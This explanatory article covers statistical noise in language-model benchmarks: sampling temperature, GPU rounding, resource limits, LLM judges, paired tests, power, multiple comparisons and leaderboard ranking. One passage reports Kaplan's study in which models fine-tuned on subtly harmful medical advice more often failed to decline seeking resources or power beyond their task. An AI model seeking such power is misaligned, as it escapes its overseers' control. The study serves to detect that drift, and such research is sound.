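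Wang examined the differences between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise was larger than prediction noise at temperature 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at zero, although Devstral-2's barely changed. An evaluator who lowers the temperature may therefore be measuring a model's performance at a setting that nobody uses.

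A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and on how many requests they process together. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may change too.

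*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size at temperature zero. With the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME 2024 and 1.04 points on the 500-problem MATH500. The AIME figure is about what it would be if each answer had an independent 50% chance of being correct. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME and 0.12 points on MATH500.

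Models that didn't reason at length varied less, by 1.7 to 1.9 points on AIME. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), models differ in this way because rounding has less effect when token probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and because shorter answers contain fewer tokens that rounding could change. Reruns on one fixed set-up can miss this variation entirely, and reruns on changing hardware mix it with ordinary sampling variation. Yuan and colleagues suggest either averaging several runs at a normal temperature or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature zero.

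### Memory, time limits and training seeds

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with the same model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, under different limits on computing resources. Removing the limits raised the success rate by 6 points compared with strictly enforcing each task's resource specification. On SWE-bench, giving agents five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

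The increase on Terminal-Bench had two causes. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and scores changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, agents could use approaches that had been impossible under tighter limits. On one task, for example, some models begin by installing many large data-science packages, which exhausts the memory if the limit is tight. Agents with different limits are in effect taking different tests, and rerunning either test would not reveal the difference. Segato recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

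Time limits can matter even more. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, and a longer time limit closed it. For GPT-5.4 mini, the longer limit cut the gap from 30 points to 5. The slower harness had mostly been running out of time. Terminal-Bench has since used Segato's method to set an eight-hour limit for every task in version 4.0, and reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

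Scores also vary between training runs. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed. They reasoned that a change to the training recipe should count as an improvement only if it raises scores by more than a change of seed does.

A significance test on the questions can't replace this check. If seeds produced only the variation that such a test accounts for, about 5% of comparisons between seeds would be significant at the 5% level. Wang found more significant differences than expected on one question-answering benchmark, nq, and fewer on another, hellaswag. A training seed can cause an excess by shifting a model's answers to many questions in the same direction, so that the changes don't cancel out. This matters to a researcher who claims that one training method is better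 than another, but not to someone choosing between two finished models.

### Judges and prompts

When a test has no answer key, evaluators often use a judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions then affect the score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes a framework called total evaluation error to measure these effects together. An evaluator runs a small pilot that combines questions, prompt wordings, judges and repeated calls in every possible way, then estimates how much variance each contributes. For n questions, V prompt wordings, M judges and K repeated calls, the main terms in the variance of the average are:

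σ²(question)/n + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(question × judge)/(nM) + σ²(repeat)/(nVMK)

The question × judge term covers disagreements between judges about particular answers, not differences in their overall strictness. Adding questions shrinks only the terms with n in the denominator. If judges' average scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error with one judge can't fall below 3 points, even with a million questions. With three judges, the minimum is 1.7 points.

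Messing applied this to AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 types of hazard. Four models answered 36 of its prompts, and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 responses to grade. Differences between the three judges made up 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses made up another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but judges reacting differently to the wording contributed a further 12.4%. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination would cost 120 times as much as the basic design and gain only another 5%.

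Three judges are very few for estimating how much judges vary in general. Messing partly addresses this by dropping each judge in turn, which leaves the judge-related share between 68% and 83%. MLCommons, the non-profit that publishes the AILuminate benchmark, paid Messing's salary for this work. Version 1.0 of AILuminate used several judges, and since version 1.2 it has used an evaluator that MLCommons trained.

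The results were very different for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the prompt terms for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings. But Messing had excluded a fifth wording that did not ask for a letter, which led to many cut-off answers. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance to 70%. That share therefore depends heavily on which prompts an evaluator accepts as fair versions of the same test.

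More data can't reduce the error that comes from relying on a single judge and prompt wording. Messing tested this on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. He had three judges assess the matches using five prompt wordings, and treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. Nominal 95% intervals from a single judge and wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches per sample, but with 2,000 matches they contained the true value only 78% of the time. The extra matches narrowed each interval around the average for its own judge and wording, which differed from the average over all 15.

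Adding judges doesn't remove errors that they all share. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare ways of correcting such errors with a small set of human labels. Suppose a judge passes 70% of 5,000 answers. On a separate sample of 200, it passes 68% while people pass 62%. One of the methods, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the 6-point difference and estimates that people would pass 64% of the 5,000 answers. This estimate is less precise than the uncorrected score. If the judge was too lenient on 20 of the 200 answers and too harsh on 8, the standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 for the uncorrected score.

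### Intervals from reruns alone

Messing lists several prominent evaluations whose published intervals cover only variation between reruns: Terminal-Bench 2.0, PaperBench, MLE-bench, those of the testing company Vals.ai, and those in OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI resamples the attempts at each problem and acknowledges that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Wang agrees about Terminal-Bench but says MLE-bench measures the total noise. If MLE-bench's error comes from repeated runs on the same tasks, as Messing describes, it includes only prediction noise.

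Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks by 17 models in six harnesses. When the models are ranked by score, the published intervals separate four of the 16 neighbouring pairs. Messing's wider intervals, which also allow for the choice of tasks and for some models suiting some harnesses better than others, separate none of these pairs.

The published intervals can still be right for some purposes. A company that has already chosen its harness wants to know how models perform in that harness, so it has no reason to include variation between harnesses. Similarly, a regulator may specify a panel of judges and want to measure that panel's average verdict. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, similarly defend treating a benchmark's questions as a fixed set, arguing that curated benchmarks often include deliberately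 awkward cases and need not represent any larger pool.

Messing accepts the point about judges. When the target is a fixed panel, the proposed 95% intervals are too wide and contain the true value 99% to 100% of the time. For the Chatbot Arena data, Messing says an interval for the fixed panel should keep the judges and wordings unchanged and resample only the matches. The framework is ambiguous about which target is the default. It treats judges as fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately, yet its standard interval includes the uncertainty of generalizing to new judges. An evaluator who uses the framework has to decide whether a different judge or harness would have been equally acceptable. If so, the error bar should include the variation between them.

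## Comparing models: paired differences, significance and power

Most people read benchmark scores to find out which of two models is better. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 500 questions once, and A scores 70% and B 67%. Their 95% intervals run from 66.0% to 74.0% and from 62.9% to 71.1%. This overlap does not settle whether A's lead could easily be chance, although readers often assume it does.

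When two scores have independent errors, the standard error of their difference is:

SE(unpaired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If two models' scores have independent standard errors of the same size, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times either one, rather than twice, because the two scores rarely err by their full amounts in opposite directions. Two equally wide 95% intervals that just touch are therefore about 2.8 standard errors of the difference apart. If the models were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 0.6% of the time, so requiring the intervals not to overlap is much stricter than testing at the usual 5% level.

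For A and B, the unpaired standard error is 2.9 points. Dividing the 3-point lead by it gives a z-score of 1.0, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. But this formula ignores that both models answered the same questions.

### Paired differences

A hard set of questions lowers both scores and may leave the gap between them almost unchanged. To make use of this, an evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on each question and treats these paired differences as the data:

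SE(paired) = √(Var(s_A − s_B) / n)

Suppose A alone is right on 40 questions and B alone on 25. The paired difference is then 1 on 40 questions, −1 on 25, and 0 on the 435 where the models are both right or both wrong. The average squared difference is 65/500, or 0.13. Subtracting the square of the average difference, 0.03², leaves a variance of 0.1291. The paired standard error is √(0.1291/500), or 1.6 points, so z rises to 1.9, just short of significance at the 5% level.

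The published scores don't determine this result. If A alone had been right on 30 questions and B alone on 15, the scores would still be 70% and 67%, but z would be 2.2 and the lead would be significant. A reader needs either the question-level results or the correlation r between the two models' scores, which gives the same answer through a formula in Miller's paper:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

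In the original example, r is 0.70. Miller therefore asks developers to publish paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations. He illustrates the need for these with two imaginary models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Only Galleon's 2.5-point lead on MATH is significant, although Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on both HumanEval and MGSM. The MGSM lead would also have been significant if Miller had ignored the clusters of translated questions.

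### What a significance test says

For A and B, the p-value is about 0.06, which means that if the two models were equally good on the super-population of questions, a gap of at least 3 points in either direction would appear about 6% of the time. It does not mean that A has a 94% chance of being better, because that chance also depends on what was plausible before the test. Nor does it mean that the models are equal, since the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.2 to 6.2 points and so includes both a tie and a 6-point lead. If the models cost the same and one must be chosen, it still makes sense to pick A, but announcing that A is better requires more evidence.

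Confusing "no significant difference" with "no difference" is most dangerous in safety testing. If the 500 questions tested safe behaviour and B were replacing A, the developer could truthfully report no significant change even though the data were consistent with a 6-point decline. A small or noisy test makes such reassurance easier to obtain.

An equivalence test requires evidence that two models perform about the same. The evaluator chooses a margin, say 5 points, within which a difference would not matter. The test must then reject both the possibility that A is better by 5 points or more and the possibility that B is, each at the 5% level. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5. For A and B the interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6, so the test does not show that they are equivalent. A claim that a new model is no less safe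 than the old one only requires rejecting a decline as large as the margin.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied this reasoning to models further trained on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model declined to seek more resources or power than its task required. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice gave the aligned answer 1.2 points less often than one trained only on correct advice. The 90% interval for this difference lay within 3 points of zero, which supports the claim that the two models behave almost equally on this measure. Several other comparisons also found no significant change, but their intervals extended beyond 5 points. Kaplan writes that these results "mean only that nothing was detected".

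Even the successful case has limitations. Kaplan planned the experiments with 5 points as the threshold for "no effect" but did not formally set it as the margin before measuring. The intervals also don't account for differences between servers, which can be up to about 3 points. Most importantly, the result applies only to the set-up he tested. With reasoning switched off, the same 75% model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often than its counterpart.

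### How noisy comparisons usually are

Wang measured paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found a convenient regularity. The paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

This corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between two models' single attempts. Wang explains it by assuming that data noise and prediction noise each make up half the variance of a score. If the same questions are hard for both models, pairing cancels the data noise and leaves the prediction noise of both models, so the difference has the same variance as one score.

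Readers can use the rule when a developer publishes only averages. On 500 questions with scores near 70%, a lead must be about 4 points to be significant. For A and B, the rule gives a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 1.6, because A and B agree more than most pairs do. The rule is a rough guide, and Wang checked it only on tests that mark each answer right or wrong, without adjusting for clusters.

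Wang also found that prediction noise is usually larger than the data noise that remains after pairing, so repeated attempts help much more when comparing models than when estimating a single score. Wang's figures for two models that score about 50% on HumanEval's 164 exercises show the combined effect.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 points | 11 points |
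| Unpaired, many attempts averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many attempts averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. Pairing the results gave a z-score of 1.7. Averaging each question's results over five successive checkpoints from each run raised it to 3.5.

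### Power and the number of questions

The leads in the table are just large enough to be significant. A model whose true lead was exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time, since chance would push the measured lead below the threshold as often as above it. The probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest true difference that a test can detect with that power is its minimum detectable effect, which is 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, to reach the threshold, and 0.84, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. In the worked case the minimum detectable effect is 4.5 points, so 500 questions were too few to detect a 3-point lead reliably. With the same rate of disagreement, the test would need about 1,130 questions to detect that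 lead with 80% power.

Miller turns this into a formula for planning an evaluation. To detect a difference δ with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of questions must be:

n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance of the difference between the models' expected scores on a question, σ_A² and σ_B² are their average prediction variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per question.

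Take Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, with data noise of 1/12 for each model, a correlation of 0.5 between their expected scores and no prediction noise. Then:

ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12

Detecting a 3-point difference therefore takes about 727 questions. The 4 November 2024 version of Miller's paper uses 1/9 instead of 1/12 and arrives at 969 questions, a third too many. Because of the same error, pairing appears to reduce the variance in this example by a third instead of by half.

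The assumption of no prediction noise matters far more than the slip. If each model makes one right-or-wrong attempt per question, each adds a prediction variance of 1/6, and the number of questions required rises to about 3,600. With ten attempts per question, it falls to about 1,020, but each model then makes 10,200 attempts instead of 3,600. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. With one attempt per question, a benchmark of 1,000 questions would reliably detect only differences of 5.7 points or more.

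*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated minimum detectable effects for GLUE, then a leading collection of language tests. On its smallest test, WNLI, with 147 questions, the minimum detectable lead over the best existing model was about 5.3 points, while papers that claimed a record reported an average gain of 1.7. On MRPC, with 1,725 questions, the figures were 1.6 and 0.6 points. By the paper's estimate, only 46% of the reported improvements it examined came from adequately powered comparisons.

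When power is low, significant results also tend to exaggerate the true difference. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of all people prefer one chatbot to another. A survey of 25 people has about a 30% chance of detecting this preference. At least 18 of the 25, or 72%, must choose the better chatbot for the result to be significant, so every significant result in its favour overstates its popularity. If researchers publish only significant gains from small benchmarks, the published gains will be too large on average.

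Finer scoring is another way to gain power. Hu (2026) argues in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that agent benchmarks discard useful information when they reduce a contest score or a gain in program speed to pass or fail. In a rerun of Terminal-Bench, models that tied on pass or fail differed more than tenfold on the underlying quantity. Graded scores help only if users care about that quantity, and they may not care about more speed once a program is fast enough.

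### Many comparisons

Developers usually make several comparisons. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its predecessor, and the developer compares them on 20 independent benchmarks at the 5% level. The chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance of at least one false improvement is about 40%, and the developer could announce only that result.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, the smallest must be no more than 0.05/20, the next no more than 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), a Gemini model beat a Grok model by 2 points on 546 patients' descriptions of their symptoms, with a p-value of 0.035. This was one of four planned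 comparisons, and Holm's correction raised the p-value to 0.104.

The correction should cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. But Chandrahas had only the average scores and so used unpaired tests, which can miss real differences when corrected for many comparisons. If Wang's rule holds for these models, all three gaps would be significant in paired tests, even after the correction.

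### Uncertainty in ranks

A model's leaderboard rank also needs an interval. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds one from paired tests with Holm's correction. If a leaderboard has 15 models, and three are significantly better than a given model and eight are significantly worse, the interval for that model's rank runs from fourth to seventh.

They applied this to 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. The ranks were clear when they treated all 570,000 combinations of question and wording as independent. When they instead treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the averages stayed the same but the intervals widened, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The wider intervals are appropriate for readers who want to know how the models would rank on subjects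 outside MMLU.

With so much data, even trivial differences become significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore suggest counting one model as better only if its lead significantly exceeds a margin, such as 2 points. However, they also describe the models as almost equivalent on virology because the tests found no significant differences. With only 100 questions, the tests could have missed sizeable differences.

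Chatbot Arena turns people's votes into a ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength θ such that model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking. Removing two of the 57,477 votes, both losses by one version of GPT-4 to far weaker models, moved that version past another version of GPT-4 into first place.

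This is a worst case rather than a measure of chance error, because removing two votes at random would almost never change the top model. It mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. In a dataset of professional basketball games, removing just 17 of 109,892 games also changed the top team. On MT-bench, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes to change the top model. They attribute this to the benchmark's expert judges and 80 carefully written questions, though MT-bench also compared only six models.

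### Publishing the best of many variants

Selection can inflate a score even when every individual measurement is fair. Suppose a developer submits K equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. The winner is likely to have been lucky, and the expected inflation is:

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

Here σ is the standard error of one variant's score, and the first factor is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2 for 27 variants. Messing chose 27 because Singh and colleagues had documented that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch and published only the top scorer.

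In Messing's sample of 4,676 matches, with a median of 163 per model, human voting would let the best of 27 variants gain 45 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, that raises the chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 56%. But models on the live leaderboard had a median of 3,464 votes at launch. At that number, Messing projects an inflation of only about 10 points, or a 51% chance of winning. That could still decide the order of two close models.

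More data helps less when a single language-model judge replaces the voters, because a developer can also exploit the judge's quirks. Messing projects 41 points of inflation at 3,464 votes with one judge and one prompt, and 7 points when averaging across three judges and five prompts. These calculations assume that the variants are equally good. If they differ, choosing the highest scorer also tends to find a better model, so only part of its advantage is luck. Retesting the chosen variant on fresh votes would remove the inflation, because luck in the first round does not carry over.

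### Whether rankings are enough

Some of these problems matter less if the order of models is more reliable than their scores. Moritz Hardt argues that it is in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In image recognition, models' accuracies changed even between similar datasets, but their rankings largely stayed the same. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different as possible from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

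He does not extend this to today's language models. Their developers train them on different data, so one model may have seen more material resembling the test. Many leaderboards also combine several tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to some of these leaderboards can change the order at the top. Rankings also don't show how large the gap between two models is. A buyer choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one needs to know whether the better model leads by half a point or by ten.
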